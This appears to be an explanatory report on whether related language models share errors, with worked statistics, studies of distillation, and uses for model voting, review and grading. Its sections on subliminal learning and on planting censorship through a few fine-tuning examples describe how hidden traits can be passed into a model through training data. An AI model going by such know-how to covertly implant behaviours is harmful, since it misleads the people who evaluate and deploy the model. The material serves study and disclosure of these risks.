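Prompts can affect overlap too. Many tests put a few solved examples before each question, and Ali found that Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters of those examples. If two models did this with the same examples, they would share errors caused by the prompt. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models that classified documents under different prompts. It used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of documents both models misclassify divided by the number that at least one misclassifies. For the company's models, this would be 60 ÷ 140,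 or 0.43, compared with about 0.05 by chance. In one of the paper's three tasks, the two highest overlaps were between runs of the same model with different prompts, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more there than the prompt wording.

An overlap score describes two particular versions of two models on one test with one set of prompts. Anyone who reports a score should also report those details, or readers can't tell whether it applies to the versions they use.

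### Accurate models leave few errors to compare

Overlap is hardest to measure when models are very accurate. Geirhos and colleagues note that error consistency requires accuracy that is neither perfect nor at the level of guessing. Suppose two models each get five of 500 questions wrong, an accuracy of 99%. If they never fail on the same question, error consistency is −0.01. One shared failure raises it to 0.19, and two raise it to 0.39. A single badly worded question could therefore change whether the models appear independent or moderately similar.

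A score based on so few errors needs an uncertainty range. Earlier researchers showed that Cohen's original formula for that range was wrong. Geirhos and colleagues instead simulated independent pairs 100,000 times to see what scores chance alone would produce. Harder questions would lead to more errors, but they might not resemble the questions the company's customers ask.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* shows how this problem arises in software. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs to the same specification, then ran a million test inputs on each of the 48 programs that passed an initial screening. Twenty-seven never failed. The correlation between two programs' failures is undefined if either program never fails, so the researchers couldn't calculate it for 615 of the 761 pairs of programs in different programming languages.

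The remaining programs failed together more often than chance predicts. At least two failed on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115, which is 3.7 times as many. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, at least two failed on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 2.7, or 155 times as many. The ratios differ mainly because the full group includes one very unreliable program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and so raised the expected number. A claim that models fail together "155 times as often as chance" means little without the counts and the group of programs compared.

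### Code, free text and agent tasks

Code is easier to compare than most free-form output because a program either passes a test or fails it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. They calculated how many tests two programs would both fail by chance, and how far the real number was from that:

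- *E* = *F*₁*F*₂ ÷ *T*, where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the numbers of tests each program fails, *T* is the total number of tests, and *E* is the expected number of shared failures
- *z* = (*O* − *E*) ÷ √*V*, where *O* is the observed number of shared failures
- *V* = *F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) ÷ (*T*²(*T* − 1)), the variance of that number under independence

For the company's two models, *E* is 10, *O* is 60 and *z* is about 17.6. If the company had asked only 100 questions and found the same percentages, *z* would have been about 5.5. So *z* measures how strong the evidence for overlap is, and it rises with the number of questions even if the degree of overlap stays the same.

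Nogueira and colleagues found that, for each problem, an average of 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. The average *z* was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. They interpret this difference as stronger correlation on difficult inputs, but part of it probably reflects the number of tests, since each problem had about 21 edge cases and only 10 ordinary tests.

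Test results can also misstate how much two programs have in common. Nogueira and colleagues inspected the code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two mathematically equivalent ways of comparing angles that gave different results under the test's rounding tolerance. Shared failures of this kind reflect the test as much as the programs.

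The amount of overlap also varies with the type of mistake, which a single score for "coding errors" would hide. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied Rust code in which models referred to software components that don't exist. The average Jaccard overlap between models was 0.44 for invented modules and 0.16 for other invented components.

The company's customers ask questions in their own words and expect written answers, so multiple-choice results may not apply. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked models the same news questions in both formats. Accuracy was lower for written answers, by an average of 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini. The extra errors don't appear in the multiple-choice results, so a multiple-choice test can't show whether models share them.

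For short written answers, Goel and colleagues suggest a version of CAPA that counts exact matches. It sets chance agreement at *p*₁*p*₂, the product of the two models' accuracies, because independent models would almost never write the same wrong answer. If the company's results were from such a test, the score would be (0.905 − 0.81) ÷ 0.19, or 0.50.

Exact matching treats "30 days" and "one month" as different answers. A judge model can group answers by meaning instead, but it lowers the measured agreement when it mistakenly separates equivalent answers and raises it when it mistakenly combines different ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found such grouping about 94% accurate for short factual answers.

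Numerical answers allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can correlate the size and direction of the errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* did this for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, but a few questions with extreme values inflated it. Methods less sensitive to those values gave 0.64 to 0.67.

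Long answers are much harder to compare. Researchers often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 25 measures of similarity on answers from 18 models. To put the measures on one scale, they used this formula:

- *N* = (*D*_random − *D*_inter) ÷ (*D*_random − *D*_intra)

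*D*_inter is the average difference between two models' answers to the same prompt, *D*_intra is the average between one model's own answers to the same prompt, and *D*_random is the average between randomly chosen answers. A score of 1 means that two models differ no more from each other than each differs from itself. The models scored 0.905 when answers were compared by embeddings and 0.341 when compared by BLEU, which measures shared wording. In a separate test, embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with human raters' judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing, while matching the answers sentence by sentence correlated at 0.606.

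None of these text measures shows whether the models make the same mistakes. Two long answers about an insurance claim could be nearly identical but disagree on whether the policy covers the damage. Jo and colleagues write that it is still unclear what a suitable baseline for free text would be. The company could avoid part of the problem by asking both models for a definite decision as well as an explanation, and comparing the decisions.

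Agents carry out tasks in many steps, so two of them can fail the same task for unrelated reasons. *DeployBench* (2026) tested agents running on five models by having them install and run research software. All five models failed 19 of the tasks. Those tasks involved an average of 3.5 kinds of problem, such as missing packages or incompatible graphics drivers, compared with 2.6 for tasks that only some models failed. A record of which models failed each task would count all 19 as shared failures, even if missing packages stopped one agent and incompatible drivers stopped another.

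*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) collected 9,374 attempts by 19 agents at the same 500 software repair tasks. Since nearly every agent attempted every task, researchers can compare them without confusing an agent's ability with the difficulty of its tasks. But each agent combines a model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and the 19 agents used 14 models and 8 frameworks. Two agents might fail at the same tasks because their models are similar or because they use the same framework. Separating those causes would require running different models in the same framework, and the same model in different ones.

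## Does shared lineage predict shared behavior?

The evidence suggests that related models share more errors on average than unrelated ones, but the difference is often small, and models with no known connection share many errors too. The insurance company therefore can't rely on lineage alone to work out which of its three models would fail together, and a card needs to disclose both lineage and behavioral overlap. A family link is a good reason to test a pair of models before relying on both, but pairs with no known link are worth testing too.

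### Hundreds of models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. Almost every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would produce. The paper then used regression to estimate how much each shared characteristic adds to a pair's error agreement rate, holding the others constant.

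| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average error agreement rate | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Chance rate | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Pairs above the chance rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Added if both models come from the same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 0.076 | No data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.05 | 0.14 |
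| Variation between pairs that the regression explains | 34% | 61% |

The accuracy row combines three coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the interaction between the two accuracies. They are 0.014, 0.013 and 0.023 on the Hugging Face data, and 0.055, 0.054 and 0.026 on Helm.

On the Hugging Face data, the regression predicts an error agreement rate of 0.40 for two models of average accuracy from different companies with different architectures. If the two models share both, the predicted rate rises to 0.54, so shared lineage does predict more overlap there. On Helm, the predicted rate is 0.62 for two models of average accuracy from the same company, but 0.74 for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A system builder who chose the second pair for variety would probably get more overlap than with the first.

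The paper also compared human ratings of how well résumés fit job descriptions with ratings from 20 models. Coming from the same company added 0.021 to the correlation between two models' errors, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

The regressions also include accuracy and, for Hugging Face, model size, so the variation they explain cannot all be attributed to lineage. Helm's regression used only company and accuracy, and accuracy accounted for most of the explained variation. Even with these other variables, 66% of the variation between Hugging Face pairs and 39% between Helm pairs remained unexplained.

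Company and architecture are also crude substitutes for lineage. Two developers can train the same architecture from scratch on different data, and a distilled model can have a different architecture from its teacher. A complete record of each model's parents might predict overlap better than company and architecture do. Researchers could test this by combining the parent links that developers declare on Hugging Face with the models' answers to individual test questions.

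### Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3

On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the AI company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, all but about four. Yet *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that its authors knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models.

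For comparison, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, while the average Helm pair did so on 60%. One of the Llama models is publicly known to be a version of the other that can also process images.

Separate training seems an unlikely explanation for a match this close. One model might descend from the other, or both might descend from a third. One company might have licensed the other's model, which would be legitimate. The leaderboard might also have recorded one model's answers under both names. The answers alone can't show which of these happened or which model came first.

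The cause of the overlap would matter less to the insurance company than its effect. If the company had used one of these models to check the other on questions like Helm's, the check would have caught almost none of their shared errors. A lineage field would have warned the company only if the models were related and at least one developer had disclosed it. Comparing their public answers revealed the overlap without help from either developer.

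### Accurate models share more errors

Goel and colleagues used CAPA and found a similar link between accuracy and overlap. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then calculated each model's average similarity to others in its group. They compared only models from different developers, so that similarities between one company's successive models wouldn't produce the result. Similarity rose with accuracy on two benchmarks and within the individual subjects of each. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A few models with an unusual architecture, Mamba, also appeared to show it.

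Goel and colleagues also took their data from the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their result is not fully independent confirmation. Excluding pairs from the same developer doesn't exclude all related models, because one company can fine-tune or distill another's model, as Developers B and C did with Developer A's.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. Suppose 3% of a test's listed answers are wrong, two models give the right answer to all of those questions, and their errors on the other questions are independent. If each model scores 66%, the faulty key produces a correlation of only about 0.06 between their errors. If each scores 92%, the correlation is about 0.36, because the faulty questions now make up more than a third of each model's apparent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* raises another possibility, that accurate models may tend to choose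 wrong answers that are nearly right.

If the trend is real, lineage will become less useful for predicting overlap as models improve, because unrelated models will share so many of their remaining errors that related models could not share many more.

The probability forecasts in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* seem to show this kind of overlap between models from different developers. Errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

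Some of the events in the questions happened as early as 2019, so the models could have learned the outcomes in training. The paper flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and extremely confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set, so leaked answers don't seem to explain the result.

The paper's definition of error is a bigger problem. It subtracts the outcome, 1 or 0, from each model's forecast, so the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose two forecasters each pick a probability between 0 and 1 at random, and half the events happen. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 even though their forecasts were unrelated. The three models' forecasts were much better than random, so this example doesn't give the right baseline for them, but it shows that a correlation of 0.77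 isn't enough to establish that the models have the same blind spots. The usual human range of 0.1 to 0.3 is a fair comparison only if it comes from similar yes-or-no questions.

### Tests on models from 2026

Newer studies compare pairs of models from the same family or developer with pairs from different ones. They mostly report the correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the models are wrong on exactly the same items.

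*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models from five families using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judge models choose the better of two responses.

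| Test | Same family or developer | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed subjects | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Most of the differences favor mixing families, but they are small compared with the overlap that remains. The harder test in Chen's study had only 200 questions, so its difference of 0.02 could easily be noise. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* couldn't distinguish correlation within families from correlation between families in rough estimates of unknown quantities.

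Hossain and colleagues tested the most recent models in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56, higher than the 0.42 for three Gemini models on the same 400 pairs of responses. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT, Claude and Grok were also each about 92% accurate, so each made only about 32 errors, and a few faulty labels could account for much of their correlation. The researchers tested the effect of wrong labels, but on less accurate open-weight models, where such labels matter much less.

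Leading models shared far fewer errors with those weaker open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Unequal accuracy limits the possible correlation, but at accuracies of 89% and 66% the limit is about 0.49. In this test, models that differed in capability had much less overlap in their errors than models that differed in developer. A weak model still isn't necessarily a good checker, because it makes many errors of its own.

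Hossain and colleagues also provide a rare comparison of close siblings. They trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Even siblings this close can differ on many individual questions, at least when they are not very accurate. Other related models, such as the Llama pair on Helm, can be nearly interchangeable.

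### Why a different family may not help much

A system builder cares how often both models accept the same false claim, and a lower error correlation doesn't always reduce this rate by much. Gorbett and colleagues split the rate into the overlap that would occur if the models' errors were independent, which depends only on their error rates, and the additional overlap from correlation.

Suppose the insurance company's drafting and checking models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would pass both models. With an error correlation of 0.36, 9.8% pass both. If the company switches to a checker from another family and the correlation falls to 0.26, the share that passes both falls to 8.2%. But if the new checker accepts 25% of false claims, that share is 9.5%, and the company loses most of the benefit of switching.

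The measured benefit of mixing families was also small. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the pair came from the same family, compared with 8.9% when it came from different families. With the other type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families was slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the company would learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing its families.

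These results come from probes, so they don't directly measure the answers a customer would see. When the researchers compared the models' own yes-or-no outputs, the average correlation was 0.25, similar to the 0.28 for the first type of probe.

None of these studies measured how much training data the models shared, which is an obvious possible cause of overlap between families. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) offers indirect evidence that the similarity starts in pretraining. Instruction training could reveal and amplify similarity between outputs but didn't introduce it, and prompts alone could make base models produce similarly uniform answers. If the similarity does start in pretraining, two developers could fine-tune their models independently and still get similar models. But the experiments didn't measure shared mistakes, only similar answers, which may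 be correct.

Shared habits in using labels can also make models' errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, and all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

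How hard people found the items explained little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, a correlation of only 0.06 remained. Jo and colleagues found that difficulty explained much more, but they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. In about half of the cases where all nine models were wrong, they chose "contradiction" too readily. These errors may reflect a different standard for contradiction from the one the human raters used, rather than a shared false belief.

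### What a student copies from its teacher

Unlike comparisons of finished models, distillation experiments can show whether lineage causes behavioral overlap, because researchers can train the same student with and without a particular teacher.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared distilled particle physics classifiers with the same classifiers trained without a teacher. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added. It can therefore make a student more accurate but less useful for catching its teacher's mistakes.

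*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) explains one way distillation can pass a teacher model's mistakes to its student. The student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, including those the teacher gives to wrong answers. Control experiments replaced the teacher's probabilities with ones that carried no information about its particular mistakes. Students trained this way were often at least as accurate as the distilled ones, but they did not show the same increase in agreement with the teacher's errors.

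In language models, the distillation method can determine whether a student picks up its teacher's error at all. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item too early in about 20% of their answers. They then compared three ways of training students that had almost never made this mistake.

| Training method | Increase in the student's error rate |
|---|---|
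| The student trains on answers the teacher wrote | 19 to 23 percentage points |
| The student writes its own answers and learns to imitate the teacher's choice at each step (forward KL) | 13 to 23 points |
| The student writes its own answers and learns from how likely the teacher finds each word it wrote (reverse KL) | Less than 0.05 points |

The last method changes a choice in proportion to how often the student already makes it, so it has almost no effect on a student that almost never ends the list early. But when a Qwen student already made this mistake in about one answer in 900, the method raised its error rate to at least half the teacher's. Training for five times as long also passed the error to three of eight students that had started without it, so a short test could miss this kind of inheritance.

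Tests that always take a model's most probable answer could miss it too, because the teachers' most probable answers were correct. Li and colleagues recommend also testing distilled students on randomly sampled answers.

All the student models came from the same broad model families as their teachers, and the researchers planted the errors, so the results don't show how many natural errors Developer C's fallback model would inherit from Developer A. They do suggest that a lineage entry should say how the developer used the teacher. Developer C's method, training on a million of the teacher's written answers, is the one that passed on the planted error at about the teacher's own rate.

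### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could pick up a teacher's preference from data that never mentioned it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it with open-weight models:

1. The researchers tell the teacher, in its instructions, that it loves a certain animal.
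2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains something other than numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in open-weight ones. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists in each run and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. In one setting, the share of a Qwen student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

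The teacher and the student start as copies of the same model, and the transfer may depend on this. One hypothesis is that a model's weights link unrelated words and numbers by accident, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. A student with the same weights has the same accidental links, so learning the teacher's numbers can also strengthen the preference for owls. In a student with different weights, "087" might be linked to something else or to nothing. If this hypothesis is right, the relevant lineage includes both a shared base model and a link through training data.

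The effect was fragile even between copies. When Nief and colleagues removed the opening instruction they had used in training, which identified the student as Qwen, the share of answers mentioning wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when the adapter was too small or too large, and when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights. They found no transfer with Llama 3.1.

A favorite animal is also very different from a false belief about insurance law. Although these experiments show that inspecting the training data can't rule out inheritance from the model that wrote it, they don't show that related models will share factual errors.

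### Censorship that did not pass, and censorship that did

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested whether a student model would pick up political censorship along with a useful skill. They work for CTGT, which sells AI to the finance industry and released the resulting models, so the company had a commercial interest in finding them free of censorship. CTGT published its test questions and code, so others can check the result.

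The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers trained the student on the teacher's answers to financial reasoning problems. They then asked both models politically sensitive questions about China and paired each question with a similar one about another country, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

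On 76 pairs of political questions, the teacher's answers about China scored 45.45 points higher than its answers about other countries. The student's gap was −1.39 points, compared with 0.43 for the original GPT-OSS-120B. The student had learned to reason better about finance without becoming noticeably more censored. But the training covered only finance, so it may have included few or no examples of censorship. The student and teacher also had different base models, which would make subliminal learning less likely.

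Independent work on an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, found some shared censorship in one related model and almost none in six others. *R1dacted* (2025) tested these models on 10,030 questions that R1 censored. The six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions, while DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4%. Because the questions were chosen for being censored by R1, other models would probably have censored fewer of them in any case, but the near absence of censorship in the six distilled models is still striking.

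The researchers then trained a Qwen model on 1,000 distillation examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With ten censored answers added, the model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it did so for 95.5%. Its scores on three reasoning tests were mostly unaffected, so ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the change.

On a model card, "trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers" could accurately describe both a student model that censored almost nothing and one that censored almost every question about Taiwan. A buyer can use the teacher's name to decide which behaviors to test for. A description of the subjects the teacher's answers covered would help the buyer judge which behaviors the student most likely picked up, though a summary could easily omit 30 examples.

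### Can one disclosure replace the other?

The insurance company could use lineage to decide which models to test first, but lineage can't replace a measurement of overlap. Its checking model is a fine-tuned copy of its drafting model, so it should test that pair first. The fallback model learned from the drafting model's answers, so the company should ask whether those answers covered insurance law and test both models on the subjects they covered. If the company replaced the checking and fallback models with unrelated ones, it would still need to run the tests.

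A measurement of overlap can't replace a lineage record either. Accurate models can share many errors without being related, and DeepSeek's distilled models showed almost none of their teacher's censorship. A low score on one test also doesn't rule out overlap in traits the test doesn't cover. If Developer A discovered that its model had learned a false claim about insurance law, it would need the lineage record to know which of its other models to check for the same error.

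## What people who combine models would gain

The argument that system builders need to know about lineage and overlap has five premises:

1. People who combine models rely on the models failing on different questions.
2. The models often fail on the same questions.
3. Builders can't see this from present model cards.
4. If cards showed it, builders would choose different models.
5. Those choices would give better results.

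The evidence is fairly strong for the first three points, and the last two are harder to support. Builders who account for overlap get better results in some tests, but the gains are usually small. Those who give up accuracy for variety usually get worse results.

A company needs its models to make different errors if they vote on answers or review or grade each other's work, but not if it only sends easy questions to a cheap model to save money or keeps a second model for outages. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, write that people who assemble teams of models still mostly use rules of thumb, such as mixing model families. Mixing families often leaves most of the overlap in place, as the previous section showed.

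*Wavering Oracles* (2026) expresses the cost of shared errors as an effective number of models:

- effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors

The seven models in that study had an average error correlation of 0.285, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent models. Someone who read all seven model cards would see each model's accuracy score but couldn't work out the equivalent number of independent models from them.

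### Three models and a majority vote

Suppose the insurance company asks all three of its models whether a policy covers a claim, yes or no, and goes with the majority. Each model is wrong on 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of claims (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and exactly two are wrong on 2.7% (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8%.

Now suppose each pair of models is wrong together on 6% of claims, like the drafting and checking models in the earlier example. Call this share *D*, and call the share on which all three are wrong *F*. Adding up the shared errors of the three pairs gives 3*D*, or 18%. This sum counts a claim once if exactly two models get it wrong, but three times if all three do. The vote fails only once on each such claim, so the extra two counts have to come off:

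- majority error = 3*D* − 2*F* = 18% − 2*F*

The pairwise figures limit *F* to between 2% and 6%. It can't be more than 6%, because any claim that all three models get wrong is also one that each pair gets wrong. It can't be less than 2%, because each model shares errors on 6% of claims with one partner and 6% with the other. Those add up to 12%, but the model is wrong on only 10%, so at least 2% of claims must be in both overlaps. The majority error is therefore between 6% and 14%.

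| Out of 1,000 claims | Independent errors | Pairs share 6%, *F* = 6% | Pairs share 6%, *F* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Exactly two wrong | 27 | 0 | 120 |
| Exactly one wrong | 243 | 120 | 0 |
| None wrong | 729 | 820 | 860 |
| Majority wrong | 28 | 60 | 140 |
| Models disagree | 270 | 120 | 120 |

One model alone would get 100 claims wrong. Two sets of models can therefore have the same accuracies and pairwise overlaps, yet voting could produce 40% fewer errors than a single model with one set and 40% more with the other.

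The ranking reverses if the company sends every disagreement to an employee instead of taking a vote. The employee reads 120 claims in each of the last two columns, but misses 60 errors in one and 20 in the other. Even with a complete description of the overlap, a builder can't tell which group of models is better without first deciding how to use them.

Chen proved that pairwise figures can't determine how often a group of three or more models will all fail together. In one of Chen's tests, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems. That is 5.2%, more than double the 2.1% predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. The format of the questions also mattered. At least one model got each of 79 graduate-level science questions right when Chen asked them as multiple choice, but every model failed on the same 10 when Chen removed the answer options.

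There are even more groups of three models than pairs, so a card couldn't list the overlap for every group. If developers or leaderboards published item-level answers, builders could calculate the overlap for any group they were considering.

### Votes rarely beat the best model

The strongest objection to the fifth premise is that accuracy matters more than diversity. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, compared the majority vote of every group of three models, drawn from pools of 20 to 30, with the group's best member. The vote was more accurate than the best member in 9.95% of groups on a broad knowledge test, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required combining facts from several documents.

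Every group could have improved on its best model, since at least one of the other two answered some question correctly that the best one missed. But the two weaker models outvoted a correct best model about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. Kim chose the best model in hindsight, which a builder can't do. When Kim instead chose it using half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won more often, in 16%, 13% and 3% of groups.

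Larger groups have the same problem. The 15-model vote on Colombian law did worse than the best single model. So did the seven-model vote in *Wavering Oracles*, which scored 88.6% compared with 95.3% for the best model. A program trained to select one of the seven answers scored 96.2%, so the models' differences had some value, but a simple vote didn't benefit from them.

A builder who chooses models only for variety can do even worse. One measure Kim examined, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with low accuracy, so choosing the most "diverse" models by that measure would mostly mean choosing the weakest. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) saw this happen with a selection rule that penalizes models for giving similar answers. By its third pick on a medical test, the rule had selected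 GPT-4.1-nano, which ranked 11th of 12 in accuracy.

Methods that weigh accuracy and overlap together do better. Turkmen and colleagues' own method picks whichever model adds the most information about the right answer, given the models already chosen. Teng and colleagues score each team on its members' accuracy, how separately they fail, and how differently they spread their probabilities over the answers. Both studies compared their method with simply taking the most accurate models:

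| Test | Most accurate models | Accuracy and overlap together |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, seven main tests, three models | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| Teng and colleagues, six further tests, three models | 66.4% | 66.7% |
| Turkmen and colleagues, medical questions, five models | 83.0% | 83.7% |
| Turkmen and colleagues, general knowledge, four models | 85.0% | 85.6% |

These experiments also give some evidence about whether builders would choose different models if they had the extra information. It changed Teng and colleagues' team on three of the seven main tests, raising accuracy on those three by an average of 1.87 points. On the other four, the most accurate team was also the one their method chose. On Turkmen and colleagues' medical test, picking by accuracy alone would have added four OpenAI models in a row to the team, but a builder could have spotted that from the developers' names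 alone. In both studies, though, a program chose the models using item-level results, and a person reading a card might choose differently.

Overlap seems most useful for choosing between models of similar accuracy. Chen tested 455 groups of three models with mixed abilities and found that voting scored an average of 10 points below the best member on a harder test and 2 points below on an easier one. Among six models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three separate answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On a math test, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

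Letting models debate before they answer doesn't seem to change this much. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models. Teams of strong models averaged 93.7% accuracy and teams of weak ones 75.6%, and using more model families didn't help once the researchers accounted for the members' strength. Most of the mixed teams in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) scored between the worst and best teams made of copies of one model.

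There are exceptions. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the better of the two same-model teams in six of eight comparisons. But on hard math problems, a team of Llama and Ministral models scored 62.0%, while Llama models debating each other scored 39.3% and Ministral models scored 20.7%. A builder would not have expected that result from the models' names or the same-model teams' scores.

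### One model reviewing another

Review is a better use for a different model than voting, because the reviewer doesn't need to outvote anyone. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine kinds of task. They measured the benefit of a checker as:

- verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all the solver's answers that are right)

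This is roughly how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. Suppose the insurance company's checking model accepts a draft whenever it would have given the same answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, it would accept 905 drafts, of which 860 (95.0%) are right, a gain of 5 points. If the two models' errors were independent, it would accept about 813 drafts and 99.6% of them would be right, a gain of 9.6 points, but it would reject about twice as many drafts.

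Consistent with this example, Lu and colleagues found that gains were largest when the checker came from a different family than the solver and smallest when a model checked itself. Gains also fell as the solver's and checker's answers became more alike. Strong solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-checking may have added so little partly because newer models already check their own work. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

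Lu and colleagues counted a base model and its fine-tuned version as two families, so some of their cross-family pairs were closely related by lineage.

The benefit of a review can also depend on which model does the reviewing. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, review each other's programs and their own:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
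|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

Codex's review left Claude's programs significantly worse than if nobody had reviewed them. An overlap score couldn't have predicted this, because the two models' overlap is the same whichever one reviews. The study was too small to establish that either order gives better final programs, but it shows that review by a different model can make programs worse.

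A builder may also be able to improve a review by raising the reviewing model's effort setting, without adding another model. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed code changes that looked plausible but were wrong, and all three accepted fewer of them at a high effort setting than at a low one. They still accepted many, and since all the reviewers were Claude models, the experiment doesn't show whether using a model from another developer would have helped more.

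### Choosing a judge

Overlap can do more damage when one model grades another, because the builder may have no answer key to reveal the mistake. Suppose the company grades its drafting model by how often the checking model gives the same answer. They agree on 905 of the 1,000 questions, so the drafting model scores 90.5%, close to its true accuracy of 90%. A rival drafting model with the same accuracy but independent errors would agree with the checker on about 813 questions and score 81.3%. The company would wrongly conclude that its own model was about nine points better than the rival.

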